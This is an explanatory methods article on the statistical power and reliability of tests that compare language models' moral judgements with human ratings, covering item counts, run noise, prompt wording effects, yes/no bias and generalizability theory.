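A minimum-effect test does not prevent exaggeration, however. A model with a true correlation of .85 passes the 12-item test only if its observed correlation is at least .94. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends reporting either the *critical effect size* (the smallest estimate that could have been significant) or an estimate adjusted for selection. The critical effect size is easy to calculate and doesn't require a guess about the true effect. For a correlation from 12 items it is .57, and a reader who knows this can see that a reported .60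 was only just significant.

In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) questioned why Gelman described the value of these two measures as rhetorical and seldom used them himself. Gelman replied on the same page that he rarely selects results by significance in his own work, but still recommends the measures to people who do. He also thinks nearly every study should have a design analysis before anyone collects data. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* argues that ordinary power analysis is enough, because high power prevents sign errors as well as missed effects.

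These positions differ less in practice than in theory, since all favour larger tests over significant results from tiny ones. A minimum-effect test is the best choice for a planned claim that a model agrees well enough with people. The exaggeration factor is more useful for explaining why a strong correlation among eight contested items will probably shrink when someone repeats the test.

### Calculating the number of items

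For 80% power, the true value has to lie 2.80 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 put 80% of the estimates above it. On Fisher's scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), so the number of items needed is

n = (2.80 / atanh r)² + 3

where atanh r is Fisher's z for the expected correlation. For r = .60, atanh r is 0.693, and n is 19.3, which rounds up to 20. The formula agrees well with the simulations by Bertoldo and colleagues, who needed 344, 125 and 60 people for correlations of .15, .25 and .35. The formula gives 347, 124 and 62.

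Noise raises the number of items needed because it lowers the expected correlation. The table uses the same reliabilities as before, .70 for one model run and .90 for the human mean ratings.

| True r | No noise | One run per item | Five runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 782 | 1,243 | 944 |
| .30 | 85 | 137 | 103 |
| .60 | 20 | 33 | 24 |
| .90 | 7 | 13 | 9 |

For a true correlation of .60, using five runs per item instead of one reduces the number of items needed by nine. This is usually worthwhile if each new item needs 40 human ratings. More runs cannot reduce the number of items needed below 22, because they do not reduce the error in the human means. For a true correlation of .10, a 30-item test is inadequate with any practical number of runs.

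The reliabilities should come from a pilot with similar items. Researchers also have to check that repeated requests produce new answers. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that an online service had returned a stored copy for 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the run noise look like zero. If the items come in clusters, n in the formula is the effective number of items, not the number of sentences.

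Seven items are enough to show that a true correlation of .90 is above zero, but that is seldom the question. To show that it exceeds a minimum, the researcher replaces atanh r with the difference between the two z values. For a true .90 and a minimum of .80,

n = [2.80 / (1.472 − 1.099)]² + 3

which comes to 60 items without noise. To show that a model with a true correlation of .92 is better than one with .90, under the assumptions in the example at the start of this section, takes about 580 items. A team with 30 scenarios can therefore check whether a model agrees with people at all, but it can't rank the best models by their correlations.

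The same problem is common outside moral tests. Anand measured how large a difference between two systems must be to be statistically significant on tests scored by a language model. The threshold was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the test, but the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Even a true difference equal to the threshold would be significant only half the time. It would have to be about 1.4 times as large to be significant 80% of the time.

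More items would not solve this, because a single judging model may favour some systems on every item. Anand found that with one judge, thresholds would remain at 0.40 to 1.09 points even with unlimited items. Adding judges reduces the problem, and asking a judge to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each separately, nearly removes it. The problem affects moral tests in which another model scores free-text replies, but not those that compare a model's ratings directly with human ones.

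### A power analysis for human judges

A power calculation covers only the source of variation that the researchers plan to repeat. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few explicit power analyses in this field. In the first experiment, people compared how seven sources responded to 12 moral scenarios: six language models and a group of people without training in philosophy. The researchers calculated that eight repeats per pair would give 85.6% power to detect a difference if the best source beat the worst in 60% of comparisons.

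In each repeat, a different person compared the same two responses; the models were not run again. Seven sources form 21 pairs, and 21 × 12 scenarios × 8 repeats gives 2,016 comparisons. The researchers generated five responses per model for each scenario but used only the first, because the five were largely similar. For the human source, they picked the best of four to six responses to each scenario.

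The 85.6% therefore applies only to judgements of these particular responses to these 12 scenarios. Adding judges makes it clearer which of two texts people prefer, but not whether the model would write an equally good text next time or do as well on another scenario. The figure also applies to the gap between the best and worst sources, and most differences between a model and the human source were smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage in identifying morally relevant features was 0.14 on the log-odds scale (p = .03), which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. If the true advantage is exactly 0.14, only about 58% of identical experiments would give a significant result.

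The second experiment shows how much the scenarios matter. In the first experiment, four of the six models were significantly better than the human source at identifying relevant features, and none was significantly worse. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. The new scenarios were harder by design, so the reversal was probably not due to chance, but adding more judges to the first experiment could not have predicted it.

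### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Researchers can get far more items by letting a model do the rating and using human ratings only as a check. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks, such as identifying a text's political position, from 21 social science datasets. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels, which they used to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one they reached using human labels.

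With ordinary, well-intentioned choices of model and prompt, about 31% of conclusions were wrong for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. Missed effects were the most common error, at 31 to 59% depending on model size, and models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. Even when the model labels correctly led to a significant result, the estimated size was wrong in 41 to 77% of cases. (This is the share of estimates with a wrong size, not the exaggeration factor defined by Gelman and Carlin.)

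Baumann and colleagues also examined how much someone could distort results by deliberately choosing a convenient model and prompt. That person could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect and hide 98.1% of the true effects. In 68.3% of cases with a true difference, at least one of the tested combinations gave a significant result with the opposite sign. This last figure measures how often deliberate selection could reverse a result, not how often sign errors happen by accident.

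The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If human labels give p = .04, a slightly different set might give p = .06, and the opposite conclusion would then count as correct. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some classifications of ideology. The average is therefore a poor guide to moral ratings, which were not the subject of the study.

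The researchers tested 21 ways of reducing the errors, most of which use some human labels. The simplest was to discard the model's labels and use only human ones. With 100 human labels, this method had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they pooled human and model labels without a correction. But a small sample of human labels misses many real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of the method's conclusions were wrong.

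Other methods use the human labels to correct the model's errors. The simplest version subtracts the model's average error on a sample that people have also rated. Suppose a model's ratings of 1,000 scenarios average 0.50, and people have rated a random 100 of them. If the model is on average 0.30 points too lenient on those 100, the corrected average is 0.20. The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the bias is estimated from only 100 scenarios. If the gaps between model and human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.10, and rating another 10,000 scenarios with the model would not reduce it.

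Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off with two more advanced corrections, *design-based supervised learning* and *confidence-driven inference*. Both reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The researchers advise using human labels alone when a false discovery would do the most damage. Corrected model labels make more sense when missing an effect would be worse or when people can label only a small part of the data. Even then, the number of human labels limits how small an effect the study can detect.

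## Variation from wording, answer format and choice of model

Repeating one prompt many times can give a precise result that holds only for that prompt. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered yes in 30.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval about 27 to 33%). Nine days later, it answered yes to the same prompt in 14 of 100 runs. When Himmelreich described the scenario in the prompt instead of only naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time.

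The interval is correct, but it covers only random variation between runs. It doesn't include the effect of changing anything that stayed the same in all 1,000 runs, such as the wording, the answer format or the day of the test. More runs would have made the interval narrower without bringing it any closer to 14% or 100%.

### Why GPT-4o rarely pulled the lever

Himmelreich was replicating a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who found that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Their prompt included the statement "You know the Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?", and required a yes or no answer. The table shows how often four models answered yes to that prompt and to three variants, with 100 runs each. The first two models answer without long reasoning.

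| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Scenario described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The difference between reasoning models and other models disappears in the last two rows. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer in 21 runs and gave no clear answer in another 48. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered a safety response, which hid the model's utilitarian view. Refusals and evasions account for most of the low rate, but the wording also affected the 31 clear answers, of which 14 were yes and 17 were no.

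The rise to 100% is good evidence of a wording effect, because describing the scenario left the question "Should I?" unchanged. The "permissible" variant is harder to interpret, because someone can consistently call an act permissible and still advise against it. When the choice was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 7% for "should I" to 92% for "permissible". That rise could reflect a real moral distinction. But on the trolley problem, GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" when a prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so the rise may partly reflect a bias towards the word "yes".

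The fall from 30% to 14% is more troubling for anyone who wants to repeat a test, because the prompt and the dated model version were the same. Pfeffer and colleagues had obtained 41.5% from that version. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers.

### Relabelled options and flipped verdicts

Even the labels on the options can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose who dies. They replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and tried other small changes, such as a different separator between the instructions and the scenarios.

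| Model | Answers changed by "(A)" and "(B)" | Lowest rate for any small change | Same answer under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 14% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 11% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg set the temperature to 0.6 and do not report how often an answer changed when the prompt stayed the same. Random variation between runs affects every comparison, so the lowest rate of changed answers for any small change to the prompt is a rough upper limit on it. This variation can explain only a small part of the 38% for Mistral 7B, but it might explain most of the 36% for Llama 3 8B.

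Swapping the order of the two scenarios changed 78% of Mistral 7B's choices. Random guessing would have changed about half, so the model was mostly choosing by label or position rather than by who would die. In an unbalanced design, this habit can look like a moral preference. In the earlier study that Oh and Demberg re-examined, the option that spared the car's passengers always had the same label, so a model that always chose one label would have seemed to give passengers' lives great weight or none. Randomising the order removes this bias from the average but not from individual answers.

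All four models in the table are from 2024 or earlier. They did much better when one option killed people and the other killed no one. As with run noise, the difficulty is mainly in contested cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models each of 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum three times, unchanged, and in 8.3% of cases the three verdicts were not all the same. They then changed the text or the instructions and counted how often the verdict differed from the original.

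| Model | Three runs not all the same | Surface edits | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

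Surface edits changed details such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In the last column, the instructions were the same but appeared in the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for general instructions, instead of the user's message.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models across repeated runs, but moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, the highest rate among them. A researcher who checked only repeated runs would have judged it the most reliable.

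Surface edits probably had a small effect on verdicts, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they changed verdicts no more than repetition did. They compare the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after a surface edit with the 8.3% of cases in which three runs of the same prompt disagreed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because three runs have three chances to disagree, while a flip compares one new verdict with the majority of three. If three runs disagree 8.3% of the time, one more run of the same prompt should differ from the majority only about 3 to 5.5% of the time. The effect of a new point of view is much too large for this problem to matter.

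The last two columns come from 100 dilemmas chosen to include equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable, so the rates for changed instructions would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of dilemmas.

None of these studies gave the reworded versions to people, whose answers also depend on wording and order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in models than in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) provide a partial comparison in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models and 150 Americans three questionnaires, on morality, sexism and racism, followed by rephrased versions of the same questions. Most models gave the same answers about as often as people did. But when the researchers reversed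 the order of the answer options, one small model gave the same answer to only 19% of the questions about sexism. They did not test people with reversed options, but they cite earlier research in which the order made little difference to people's answers.

### Paired questions: stance, word and position

A model can answer yes to "Do you approve?" because it judges the act acceptable or because it tends to answer yes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the two by asking each question in opposite forms. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 published dilemmas. Different reasoning settings brought the total to 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million requests at a temperature of 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

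In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. One form asks "Do you approve?" of the first option, and its twin asks "Do you oppose?" A model in favour should say yes to the first question and no to the second. Let p₊ be the share of runs in which it supports the option by saying yes, and p₋ the share in which it supports it by saying no. Then

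stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes": b = p₊ − p₋

Both run from −1 to 1. Three made-up models show how they work.

| Model | Yes to "approve?" | No to "oppose?" | Stance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporter | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nearly always says no | 10% | 90% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Supporter who leans towards "no" | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If "Do you approve?" were the only question used, the third model would appear undecided and the second strongly opposed. Both conclusions would be wrong, and repeating the test would only make them look more certain.

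The pull can come from the word "yes" or from its position, so Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no". If d₁ is the pull with "yes" first and d₂ the pull with "no" first, the effect of the word is (d₁ + d₂)/2 and the effect of position is (d₁ − d₂)/2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull in the study, −0.91 with "yes" first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, so the model favoured "no" and whichever word came last.

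In a third version, the models answered with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and Huang varied which letter meant which, so any remaining pull was towards an affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, this pull was 0.42, compared with only −0.08 in the ordinary yes-or-no version. Balancing the order of "yes" and "no" would not have revealed it. The pull also depended on the wording: when Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two full questions about opposite courses of action, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the intervals included zero. *Same Judgment, Different Yes (2026)* notes that survey researchers similarly distinguish a person's attitude from the way the person turns it into a yes or no.

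These pulls are strongest when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here θ is the model's stance, estimated from separate ratings, m is how far the question form shifts it, and s is how gradually the answers change from no to yes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For an undecided model (θ = 0), p₊ is .73 and p₋ is .27, a pull of 0.46. If θ is 0.8, they are .99 and .95, and the pull is only 0.04. The same model would therefore seem almost free of bias on a list of clear cases and badly biased on contested ones.

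Ratings were more consistent than yes-or-no answers. Huang had the models rate both options in 24 forms, which varied the scale, its direction and the moral term. The estimated stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is encouraging for tests that compare models' ratings with average human ratings. Another solution was to let a model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of .87 with those from the ratings.

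### Forty per cent identical answers

Huang's rating data also show that repeating a question adds little variation. When a configuration rated the same dilemma several times in the same form, all its answers were identical in 40% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. For a typical configuration, random variation between runs made up 9.8% of the variance between forms, and wording and format made up the rest. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" had the largest effect. Using a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 made little difference.

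Huang calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 18 dilemmas rather than the requests. Each configuration answered about 59,000 requests, but because they all concerned the same 18 dilemmas, resampling them would show almost nothing about how results might differ on other dilemmas. The interval for GPT-5.6-Luna's 0.42 runs from 0.27 to 0.58, which is wide for such a large study but reasonable for 18 items. It does not account for variation between question forms, so it does not cover the much lower values that Huang found after rewriting the questions.

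### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* is a method that psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s to handle several sources of variation together. It splits the variance of scores among items, wordings, models and runs, and then projects how reliable another design would be. If every model rates every item in every wording, the variance of a single rating is

v_i + v_w + v_m + v_iw + v_im + v_wm + v_iwm + v_e

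In a November 2026 tutorial, Kishore works through an example in which three models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method and are not estimates for real models.

| Part | Source of the variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| v_i | Stable differences between items | 1.089 |
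| v_w | Some wordings give higher ratings to everything | 0.053 |
| v_m | Some models give higher ratings to everything | 0.077 |
| v_iw | Wordings rank the items differently | 0.052 |
| v_im | Models rank the items differently | 0.154 |
| v_wm | The effect of a wording on all ratings depends on the model | 0.009 |
| v_iwm | Particular combinations of item, wording and model | 0.072 |
| v_e | Run noise and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

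For a correlation, only the parts that change the order or spacing of the items count as error. With W wordings, M models and K runs of each combination,

error = v_iw/W + v_im/M + v_iwm/(WM) + v_e/(WMK)

reliability = v_i / (v_i + error)

With one of each, the error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so the reliability is 1.089/1.475 = .74.

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per item | Reliability |
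|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |

Running one prompt five times instead of once raises the reliability by only .04, and even unlimited runs would leave it at .80. Running two wordings on each of two models takes only four calls and gives higher reliability than the five runs.

The usual check, comparing repeated runs of one prompt, gives a reliability of about .93 for the same data. The quirks of that prompt and model recur in every run, so this check counts them as stable differences between items: (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/1.475 = .93.

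The parts v_w, v_m and v_wm shift all items together, so they count as error only if a researcher cares about the level of the ratings. Counting them lowers the reliability of a single call from .74 to .67.

The method needs more than a few wordings and models to estimate their effects well. With three models, the 95% interval for v_m runs from 0.02 to 4.14, which is almost uninformative. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write.

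### How much the usual error bars leave out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this theory to real data on the safety of models' replies and on political ideology. In these two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected error bars were roughly two to three times as wide.

In the safety application, three models judged 141 replies to risky requests. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final score, disagreements about particular replies for 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions by itself for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many model calls. Increasing this to five wordings and eight runs cut the error by only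 another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original design.

More data can make the usual 95% intervals less reliable. Messing compared models' verdicts on which of two chatbot replies was better, using one judge and one wording at a time. The intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result for a single judge and wording.

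Two differences between the studies may explain why wording had only a tiny effect in the safety data but larger effects in the moral studies. Messing's wordings had to keep the same task and answer format, while Huang and Oh and Demberg both deliberately changed labels, order and format. Most of the safety replies were also clear cases, with 94% of the verdicts "safe". Contested moral dilemmas are more like the dilemmas near a tie in Huang's study, so wording may matter more for them.

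### When variation is not error

Averaging over models makes sense when they act as interchangeable judges, for instance to classify free-text replies. Most moral tests, however, measure how well one particular model agrees with people. Other models' ratings are irrelevant to that, even if including them would raise the reliability. Messing's corrected error bars account for the use of new judges, and he acknowledges that they are too wide for conclusions about only the judges in the study.

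In Kishore's terms, the model is then fixed, and its way of ranking the items (v_im) counts as signal instead of error. For four wordings and three models, treating the models as fixed raises the reliability from .93 to .98. With one fixed model, the reliability is .84 for a single call per item, .89 for four runs of one wording and .96 for one run of each of four wordings. Varying the wording is therefore still better than repeating it, at least in these simulated data.

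A new wording may ask a different question. Kishore treats a paraphrase that changes what the test measures as a different test. By that standard, "Is it permissible?" and "Should I?" are probably different tests, and some of Huang's differences between "acceptable", "right" and "should" may also reflect different questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the question in the version that removed the request for a verdict. That version changed 55% of the verdicts, but a model that offers advice when nobody asks for a judgement hasn't contradicted itself. In the earlier examples that reworded the scenario to change its meaning, the ratings ought to change.

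Some apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact? (2025)* tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid rules for extracting answers. The variation fell substantially when another model judged whether each answer was right. Messing found a similar problem in a multiple-choice test. One wording didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they gave one. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. In a moral test, a program that looks for "yes" or a number could similarly mis-score a careful refusal.

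Mean human ratings usually come from a single wording, so the fairest comparison gives the model that same wording. Averaging the model's ratings over ten wordings shows how stable its judgement is, but the human ratings still contain the effects of their one wording. Asking people to rate some of the other wordings too would solve this, but few teams can afford it. A reasonable compromise is to report the result for the original wording first, with the range over the others beside it.

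### Dividing a fixed budget

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors (2026)* also shows that new items help more than repeats if only the number of answers is limited. According to a formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges (2026)*, once a test covers every item on a fixed list, only the noise in the calls is left to reduce. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 answers per model between new programming tasks and repeats of selected ones. Their intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

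Wordings complicate the choice, because new items cannot remove an error that one wording causes in all of them. For the average gap between a model's ratings and people's, the earlier formula for items and runs gains two terms:

variance of the average = v_b/n + v_w/W + v_bw/(nW) + v_e/(nWK)

v_w measures how much a change of wording shifts the average gap, and v_bw measures how much that shift varies from item to item. Suppose, as before, that the standard deviations are 1.0 between items and 0.5 between runs. For wording, suppose they are 0.3 for the shift in the average gap and 0.5 for the shifts in single items. The table shows several ways to use 120 calls.

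| Items | Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 10, with four per item | 1 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 10, with one per item | 1 | 0.15 |

Running one prompt four times is the worst use of the money. Testing 30 items in four wordings is better than testing 120 items in one, and it needs only a quarter as many human ratings. The designs in the last two rows rotate the wordings, using each one for an equal share of the items. Rotating ten wordings limits the effect of an unusual one at no extra cost. Rotation works well for averages, but it can distort a correlation, because a wording that makes the model harsher would lower the ratings of only the items it is used with. For a correlation, every item should appear in every wording.

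Messing found the same order of priority in real data, on a test with right answers and a pool of 200 questions. The best plan was to use every question before adding wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Once every question was in use, adding wordings eventually cut the error to about half the lowest error possible with one wording.

The best way to divide calls among items, wordings and repeat runs depends on variances that are unknown before a pilot. A pilot of 30 items in eight wordings, with two runs of each, is enough to show whether wording or run noise matters more for the model being tested. It takes 480 calls, which at a cent per call cost $4.80, about the same as human ratings for one new item. Spreading the calls over several days costs nothing extra, and would have shown Himmelreich's drop from 30% to 14% as variation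 within one study instead of a contradiction between two.
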